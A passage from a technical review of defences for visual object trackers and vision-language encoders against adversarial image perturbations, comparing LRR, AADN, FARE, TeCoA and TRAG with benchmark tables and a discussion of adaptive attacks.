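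LRR doesn't always bring precision this close to the clean score. On TrackingNet, a larger dataset, it raised the ResNet-50 version's precision under SPARK from 29.6 to 55.1, compared with 69.4 on clean video. It also lowers precision when there is no attack, from 91.4 to 87.8 on OTB100, a set of 100 everyday videos. Precision on OTB100 after repairing CSA attacks was 89.4, higher than on repaired clean video. This may be because LRR was trained only on perturbed frames and alters clean ones that need no correction.

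Much simpler repairs also recover most of the loss. When Chen and colleagues shrank each search region to 40 per cent of its width and height and enlarged it again, the ResNet-50 version's average precision under the four attacks on OTB100 was 81.2, compared with 56.4 with no defence and 87.7 with LRR. Resizing lowered precision on clean video more than LRR did, to 82.7, so LRR is the better defence. But the perturbations must have been fragile for resizing to undo so much of their effect.

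### How much the text contributes

The next table averages precision over both trackers and, in the attacked columns, over all four attacks. DISCO is an earlier method that repairs each frame separately.

| Repair | UAV123, clean | UAV123, attacked | OTB100, clean | OTB100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9 | 46.2 | 88.5 | 49.0 |
| DISCO | 76.9 | 75.5 | 84.5 | 81.0 |
| LRR without moving the reading points | 79.0 | 77.4 | 86.8 | 83.3 |
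| LRR with moved points but no text | 79.6 | 77.7 | 87.1 | 83.8 |
| Full LRR | 79.2 | 78.4 | 86.7 | 85.7 |

Text added 0.7 points on UAV123, about two per cent of the total recovery, and 1.9 points on OTB100. Its largest gain on these two datasets was 3.4 points, for the ResNet-50 version under CSA on OTB100. On clean video, the version without text did slightly better. The results suggest that most of the protection comes from rebuilding pixels from their neighbours, although Chen and colleagues call the language guidance a major contribution. The scores are averages of three runs, reported without a measure of spread, so some of the smaller gains may be due to chance.

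A test with the wrong word, such as "dog" for a car, is missing and would be useful. If the score stayed the same, the meaning of the text would not matter. Even the right word would not distinguish the two white cars in the street scene, because LRR would assign "car" to both.

A later defence seems to gain more from text, but the test of this probably used random noise instead of an attack. Wang, Liu and colleagues, in *Semantic Feature Purification for Adversarially-Aware RGB-T Tracking*, use generated descriptions to correct a tracker's internal features instead of the input pixels. Their tracker, SFPT, follows one object in paired colour and thermal video. On the LasHeR dataset, removing the text lowered its success score, a measure of box overlap, from 56.5 to 53.5. This test appears to use the same set-up, at 1/255, as the paper's general robustness test, whose scores at 4/255 are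 identical to those for Gaussian noise. Under a PGD attack at 4/255, SFPT raised success only from 21.3 to 30.2, compared with 55.1 for the original tracker without an attack.

### An attacker who includes the repair

Chen and colleagues computed their attacks against the tracker alone and report no attack that optimises through LRR. An attacker who knows about LRR could include it when computing the gradient, as with the filters tried against FADE, because LRR consists of networks and weighted sums.

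A similar defence shows how much this can matter. In *Enhancing Tracking Robustness with Auxiliary Adversarial Defense Networks*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) present AADN, a network that repairs each frame without using text. They tested it on SiamRPN++, then repeated the attacks with the repair included. The table gives precision on OTB100, multiplied by 100, when AADN repairs only the search region. The DFA attack makes the target's features resemble the background.

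| Attack | No defence | AADN | AADN, attack adapted to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSA | 49.1 | 76.6 | 63.6 |
| DFA | 51.7 | 79.4 | 66.3 |
| IoU Attack | 64.4 | 82.4 | 82.6 |

CSA and DFA use trained generators, and retraining them removed almost half of AADN's benefit. On another dataset, VOT2018, the retrained CSA made the defended tracker lose its target more often than the undefended one. Adapting IoU Attack did not make it more effective. If LRR lost the same share of its benefit under CSA, the ResNet-50 version's precision on OTB100 would fall from 89.4 to about 69. This estimate is rough because the two defences differ and because an attack that optimises each frame through the repair could do more damage than a retrained generator.

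The text gives the attacker another target, because CLIP's image encoder chooses the category and small perturbations can mislead it. If an attacker altered the first frame so that CLIP chose "tree" for the parked car, the wrong text would guide the repair of every later frame. The damage might be small, because LRR works almost as well without text. But wrong text could do more harm than no text, and Chen and colleagues don't test this.

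### Later repairs and newer attacks

Later work also cleans frames before they reach the tracker. Xu, Gao and colleagues, in *Towards effective and efficient adversarial defense with diffusion models*, use a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. Speed is a serious obstacle for this approach. When Chen and colleagues tried DiffPure, a diffusion defence made for still images, 50 steps took 3.4 seconds per frame and raised precision under RTAA only to 54.2, compared with 86.9 for LRR. *Towards adversarial defense with multi stage information fusion* (2026) combines several denoising stages and adjusts their weights to preserve detail. It reports substantial recovery on six datasets.

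*Improving adversarial robustness of visual trackers via feature regularized adversarial training* (Wu, Yu and Liu, 2026) lists weak protection against adapted attacks and slow preprocessing among the faults of existing tracking defences. The paper's method retrains the tracker instead of repairing its input.

*TrackShield* (2026) monitors a multi-object tracker's internal state, including the number of detections and new tracks in each frame. It is designed for attacks that overload a tracker with work, but these counts might also reveal FADE's query flooding. As with LRR, the attacker optimised the frames against the undefended system.

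Newer attacks look stronger than the ones in these tests. The attack in *Adversarial Attack for RGB-Event based Visual Object Tracking* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lowered the precision of CEUTrack, a transformer tracker, from 73.7 to 4.7 on ordinary colour frames. CEUTrack had no defence, so the result doesn't show whether LRR would help. *Saliency aware adversarial attacks on visual trackers* (2026) uses text descriptions of the target to decide which features to disturb, so these descriptions can help attackers as well as defenders.

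### From a marked object to a description

Applying LRR to TransRMOT would require several changes. A referring tracker starts without a marked target, so CLIP couldn't use one to choose a category. The user's expression could replace the category, and altered pixels can't change that expression. But LRR was trained on category names, not on phrases such as "the left cars which are parked". The version without text would be easier to adapt and, on the evidence above, would work nearly as well.

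Motion is a bigger problem because LRR combines colours from the same position in successive frames. In a single-object tracker, the search region follows the target, so the target stays near the same place in it. In full frames filmed from a moving car, the same position may show a parked car in one frame and the road in the next. A repair for referring trackers would probably have to align the frames first.

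The repair would also be slow. LRR takes 39 milliseconds per search region and SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50 takes another 16, so together they can process about 18 frames a second. A KITTI frame has about seven times as many pixels as the search region, which is normally 255 by 255. If the repair time grew in proportion, a full frame would take roughly 280 milliseconds, almost three times the interval between KITTI's frames.

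Chen and colleagues note that research on attacks and defences has largely left out trackers guided by language, and that LRR's effect on motion blur needs study. LRR's success against pixel noise therefore doesn't show that it would protect a tracker from VEIL's simulated sound attack.

### Descriptions that change during the video

Some single-object trackers revise the description as the target changes. In *Dynamic Parsing and Updating Natural Language Specification using VLMs*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) divide a description into the target, its attributes and the background. A multimodal language model edits the wording, and the tracker then adjusts the attributes to the current frame, using the image regions whose vectors are most similar to that of the target's name. The name stays fixed, which should prevent the description from drifting to another kind of object.

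This could help if an outdated description made the target harder to recognise. The benchmarks Wang and colleagues name are ordinary tracking datasets without attacks. An attack could also make the revision a weakness, because the new attributes come from pixels the attacker controls. In the street scene, the fixed word "car" fits both white cars, while "parked" would probably belong to the part the tracker revises. A perturbation that changed this part could make the description fit the moving car, and the error might persist if later revisions built on it.

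## Training image and text encoders to resist perturbations

Adversarial training changes the model, whereas LRR only repairs the input frames. The model trains on images perturbed with PGD and learns to give the right output for them. In systems that match images with words, researchers mostly apply this to CLIP's image encoder, because many other models contain it. The hardened encoder is the same size as the original, so it would add no delay per frame.

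The results below come from models that match whole images to texts or answer questions about images. A search found no test of a hardened CLIP encoder on any tracker, including referring trackers, or on grounding.

### Two training objectives

Ordinary adversarial training damages CLIP. As *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025) explains, it trains the image encoder on category labels without the text encoder, so the image vectors no longer line up with the text vectors. TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), from *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (Mao, Geng and colleagues, 2022), keeps the texts in the loss. Let $\phi$ be the image encoder, $\psi$ the frozen text encoder, $x$ a clean image, $z$ its attacked version and $t_y$ the correct text. The training solves

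$$\min_\phi\ \sum_{(x,y)}\ \max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ -\log\frac{\exp(\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_y))/T)}{\sum_k\exp(\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_k))/T)} .$$

For the inner maximum, PGD searches for the perturbation that most shifts the image's match from the correct text towards the wrong ones. The outer step then adjusts the image encoder so that the perturbed image still matches the correct text best. The texts are short captions made from the 1,000 category names of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs.

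The table gives invented cosines for a photograph of a car, with only two captions and CLIP's usual $T$ of 0.01.

| Image and encoder | "a photo of a car" | "a photo of a truck" | Probability of "car" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, original encoder | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| Attacked, original encoder | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 4.02 |
| Attacked, after training | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.31 |

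The attack changes the two cosine similarities by only 0.05 and 0.01, which is enough to reverse the answer. TeCoA raised CLIP's accuracy under attack by more than 31 points on average across ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, point out two weaknesses in TeCoA. Its loss includes only ImageNet's category names, so training can distort an image's similarity to any other text. The loss also ignores the length of the image vector, which matters to multimodal language models that use the vector at its full length. Their own method, FARE, uses neither labels nor texts. With $\phi_0$ as the original encoder, the loss for each image is

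$$\mathcal L_{\text{FARE}}=\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \lVert\phi(z)-\phi_0(x)\rVert_2^2 .$$

Suppose the original encoder gives a clean image the vector $(3,4)$, and the trained encoder gives the attacked image $(6,8)$. Both vectors have the same cosine with every text vector, so TeCoA's loss is the same for both, but FARE's loss, the squared distance between them, is 25. Because FARE keeps the vectors close to the originals, the new encoder can replace the old one inside another model without retraining that model. The training takes about 0.2 per cent of the computation used to train the original CLIP.

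Keeping the vectors close also limits how far any similarity can move. For every text $t$,

$$\big|\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_0(x),\psi(t))\big|\le\frac{2\,\lVert\phi(z)-\phi_0(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert\phi_0(x)\rVert_2}.$$

Schlarmann and colleagues prove this for clean images, but the proof works for any two image vectors. If the original vector has length 10 and the attacked one lies within 0.5 of it, the cosine similarity with any text vector changes by at most 0.1.

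### TRAG: penalising the shifts that matter to texts

FARE penalises shifts of the image vector equally in every direction, although some shifts barely affect which text fits best. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Guan and Zhang, 2026) presents TRAG, which penalises shifts most heavily in the directions in which text vectors vary most.

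To find these directions, they take the 1,000 ImageNet names and compute how the text encoder's output would respond to small changes in the vectors that represent each name's words. This gives one matrix of direction weights per name. For each training image, TRAG averages the matrices, with more weight on the names that the original CLIP considers similar to the clean image. If $\Delta r$ is the shift from the original clean vector to the new attacked one, both scaled to length 1, and $M_x$ is the averaged matrix, the penalty is

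$$\mathcal L_{\text{TRAG}}=\Delta r^\top M_x\,\Delta r .$$

In two dimensions, $M_x$ might have the weights 1.6 and 0.4 on its diagonal. The penalty for a shift of 0.1 is then 0.016 in the first direction and 0.004 in the second. With equal weights, it would be 0.010 in both. TRAG adds 15 times this penalty to TeCoA's loss, in the hope that small changes around known names also cover meanings that no name expresses.

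The next table gives average accuracy, in per cent, for a small version of CLIP (ViT-B/32) on a similar set of 16 classification datasets. The budget was 2/255 in both training and testing. AGFT, another recent method, trains the encoder to reproduce the original model's graded predictions instead of hard labels.

| Encoder | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 65.60 | 0.35 |
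| TeCoA | 49.20 | 26.33 |
| FARE | 57.09 | 29.34 |
| AGFT | 56.35 | 33.60 |
| TRAG | 59.60 | 35.09 |

These scores come from white-box attacks on each hardened encoder, so they are more trustworthy than LRR's, which come from attacks that did not account for the defence. TRAG's averages varied by only a few hundredths of a point over five training runs, so its lead is not due to chance.

The text-based directions add less than a point to each of TRAG's scores. Cui and colleagues also trained an encoder with TRAG's recipe but an equal penalty in all directions, and it reached 58.69 per cent on clean images and 34.44 per cent under attack. Most of TRAG's lead over FARE under attack probably comes from combining a distance penalty with TeCoA's labelled loss. The averages also include ImageNet, on which TRAG trained with labels. Without ImageNet, TRAG's lead over FARE on clean images shrinks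 from 2.5 points to 1.7.

All of these methods reduce accuracy on clean images. TRAG loses 6 points on average at a perturbation budget of 2/255 and 11 at 4/255, where its accuracy under attack is only 22.18 per cent. VEIL and FADE use 8/255, for which Cui and colleagues report no results. Hardened encoders may also do worse on naturally difficult images. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested a hardened CLIP on such images in classification, segmentation and question answering, and it did worse than the original in most cases.

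### When the attacker changes the words

Cui and colleagues also tested retrieval on Flickr30k, after training the encoders on image-caption pairs from the web. The model ranks 5,000 captions for each of 1,000 photographs, and the score is the percentage of photographs for which it ranks a correct caption first. The text attack replaces one word per caption. CoCa is a larger model that combines CLIP-style matching with caption writing.

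| Model and training | Clean | Image attacked | Text attacked | Both, separately | Both, jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, original | 82.6 | 0.3 | – | – | – |
| CLIP, TeCoA | 69.2 | 45.0 | 23.2 | 12.6 | 33.3 |
| CLIP, FARE | 78.7 | 52.5 | 31.7 | 17.0 | 36.6 |
| CLIP, TRAG | 81.1 | 58.7 | 33.1 | 17.9 | 43.0 |
| CoCa, original | 89.1 | 6.9 | – | – | – |
| CoCa, TeCoA | 76.3 | 43.5 | 24.1 | 11.4 | 29.1 |
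| CoCa, FARE | 84.9 | 61.6 | 34.4 | 20.5 | 41.7 |
| CoCa, TRAG | 87.0 | 67.4 | 39.5 | 24.2 | 48.4 |

Replacing a single word did more damage to the hardened models than perturbing the image, as expected given that the training left the text encoder unchanged. Some replacements may also change what the caption describes, in which case the lower score doesn't reflect a weakness in the model. Without scores for the original models under the text attack, it is unclear whether hardening the image encoder helps against changed words. On CLIP, FARE and TRAG keep almost the same share of their clean scores, 40 and 41 per cent, so TRAG's lead of 1.4 points may only reflect its better matching on clean data. On CoCa, TRAG keeps 45 per cent and FARE 41.

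The joint attack computes each image perturbation using a changed caption, yet it does less damage than changing the caption alone. It is evidently weak, so the column for separate attacks is a better guide to what an attacker could achieve.

*Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAF, a method for hardening the text encoder too. LEAF improves accuracy when the text is under attack and preserves the benefits of a hardened image encoder. Only hardening the image encoder would matter against VEIL, which doesn't change the user's words.

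### Which referring trackers could use such an encoder

TransRMOT and TempRMOT don't contain CLIP, so a hardened CLIP encoder can't be swapped into them. Making them robust would require training the trackers themselves on perturbed video, and PGD would add several extra passes to every training step.

iKUN, which selects among finished tracks, is a better candidate. Du, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *iKUN*, use CLIP's ResNet-50 image encoder on a crop of each tracked object and on the full frame, over eight frames, and compare the result with the description by cosine similarity. An extra module mixes the description into the image features before the comparison. Du and colleagues added it because one car can fit many descriptions, of its colour or its movement for example, and a single fixed vector matches them all badly. The best version of the module raised HOTA on Refer-KITTI from 39.09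 to 43.75.

iKUN's design makes it harder to simply swap in a hardened image encoder, because iKUN uses the grid of features inside the encoder, while FARE's loss directly controls only the final vector. Du and colleagues also froze only the text encoder, so the image encoder kept training on clean tracking data, which could gradually undo the hardening. The type of encoder may also matter. On a ResNet version of CLIP somewhat larger than iKUN's, average accuracy under attack was 20.26 per cent with FARE and 29.54 with TRAG, compared with 45.03 and 49.54 on a large transformer version.

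Even a perfectly hardened encoder would protect only iKUN's choice among existing tracks. An attacker could still use tracker hijacking or the F&F attack on the separate detector, and a correct referring score doesn't help if the parked car no longer has a box.

Other trackers depend less on CLIP's similarity between image and text. *Rethinking Two-Stage Referring-by-Tracking in Referring Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) replaces the cosine with a trained network that compares the object's features with the words, so FARE's limit on cosines wouldn't apply to its scores. In ReferGPT, by Chamiti, Di Bella and colleagues (2025), a multimodal language model writes a caption for each object, and CLIP compares the caption with the user's query. This comparison doesn't use CLIP's image encoder, so a perturbation would have to mislead the model that writes the captions.

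The best evidence on such models comes from LLaVA, a multimodal language model that contains CLIP's image encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues perturbed images to try to make LLaVA output one of six chosen sentences, using 25 images per sentence, 10,000 steps and a perturbation limit of 4/255. The attack always succeeded with the original encoder but never with encoders trained using TeCoA or FARE at the same limit.

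But making a model produce a whole sentence is difficult, and YesTrack's attacker only has to turn a yes into a no. On VQAv2, a set of ordinary questions about images, LLaVA with the FARE encoder answered 68.3 per cent correctly on clean images and 30.5 per cent under attack. The original encoder scored 0 per cent under attack, so FARE helped considerably, but the attack still eliminated more than half of the correct answers. Even without an attack, hardening made LLaVA worse at judging whether an object is in the picture, a yes-or-no task close to YesTrack's. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 84.5 to 76.3.

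### Telling similar objects apart

A model can have high average accuracy and still perform poorly on objects that look alike. The table breaks down the small CLIP model's scores before and after TRAG.

| Dataset | Categories | Original, clean | TRAG, clean | TRAG, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 10 broad ones | 97.28 | 95.69 | 80.99 |
| Caltech-256 | 257 broad ones | 84.66 | 81.20 | 57.37 |
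| Stanford Cars | 196 models of car | 58.62 | 45.29 | 11.40 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 100 types of aircraft | 19.17 | 13.47 | 3.45 |

TRAG protects fairly well when the model has to recognize broad categories, but gives little protection when it has to distinguish one car from another. Based on FARE's inequality, a likely reason is that an attack can more easily reverse the order of two objects when their cosines are close. If it can change each cosine by up to 0.1, it can't reverse the order of objects with cosines of 0.8 and 0.5, but it may reverse 0.80 and 0.79. The number of categories can't explain the difference in protection, since Caltech-256 has more categories than Stanford Cars.

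TeCoA's training texts add to the problem because no ImageNet category separates parked cars from moving ones, so its loss stays the same if training erases that difference. On Stanford Cars, TeCoA lowered clean accuracy from 58.62 to 25.28 per cent, while FARE, which doesn't use the categories, lowered it only to 48.71. For a referring tracker, FARE's objective or TRAG's added penalty therefore seems safer than TeCoA alone.

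None of the training objectives can add information that the original vector lacks. Crops of the two white cars may look almost the same, and FARE would at best keep both vectors where the original CLIP put them. Li and colleagues criticise earlier referring trackers in the DKGTrack paper for matching objects to the sentence as a whole, which makes similar objects easy to confuse even on clean video.

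Hardening may be more useful for recognising the same object again. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that hardened encoders are better than the originals at judging which of two images looks more like a third, even without an attack. They also make searches for similar images more robust. Trackers such as FairMOT solve a related problem when they compare people's appearance across frames, but two pedestrians in dark coats are harder to tell apart than most pairs of photographs.

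### A first test on grounding and tracking

Wang, Zhang and Yang ran the closest experiment on a model that finds and follows objects. They retrained the final layers of SAM 3's detector but gained little robustness. Training the image encoder to resist perturbations would address their attack more directly, because the attack seems to work mainly through the image features.

For grounding, ReCLIP would be easy to test first, because it relies on CLIP and VEAttack misled it by attacking only the image encoder. A researcher could replace that encoder with a FARE encoder, recompute the attack against it and measure how much accuracy returns.

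Testing on iKUN would take more work, because the rest of the tracker has to learn to use the new features. If iKUN were given perfect tracks, any error would come from matching them to the words. The most informative frames would be those where a referent and a similar object appear together, scored separately at 2/255 and at VEIL's 8/255. An encoder could look robust in a classification test because it still recognised both objects as cars, but fail this test because it could no longer tell which one the user meant.
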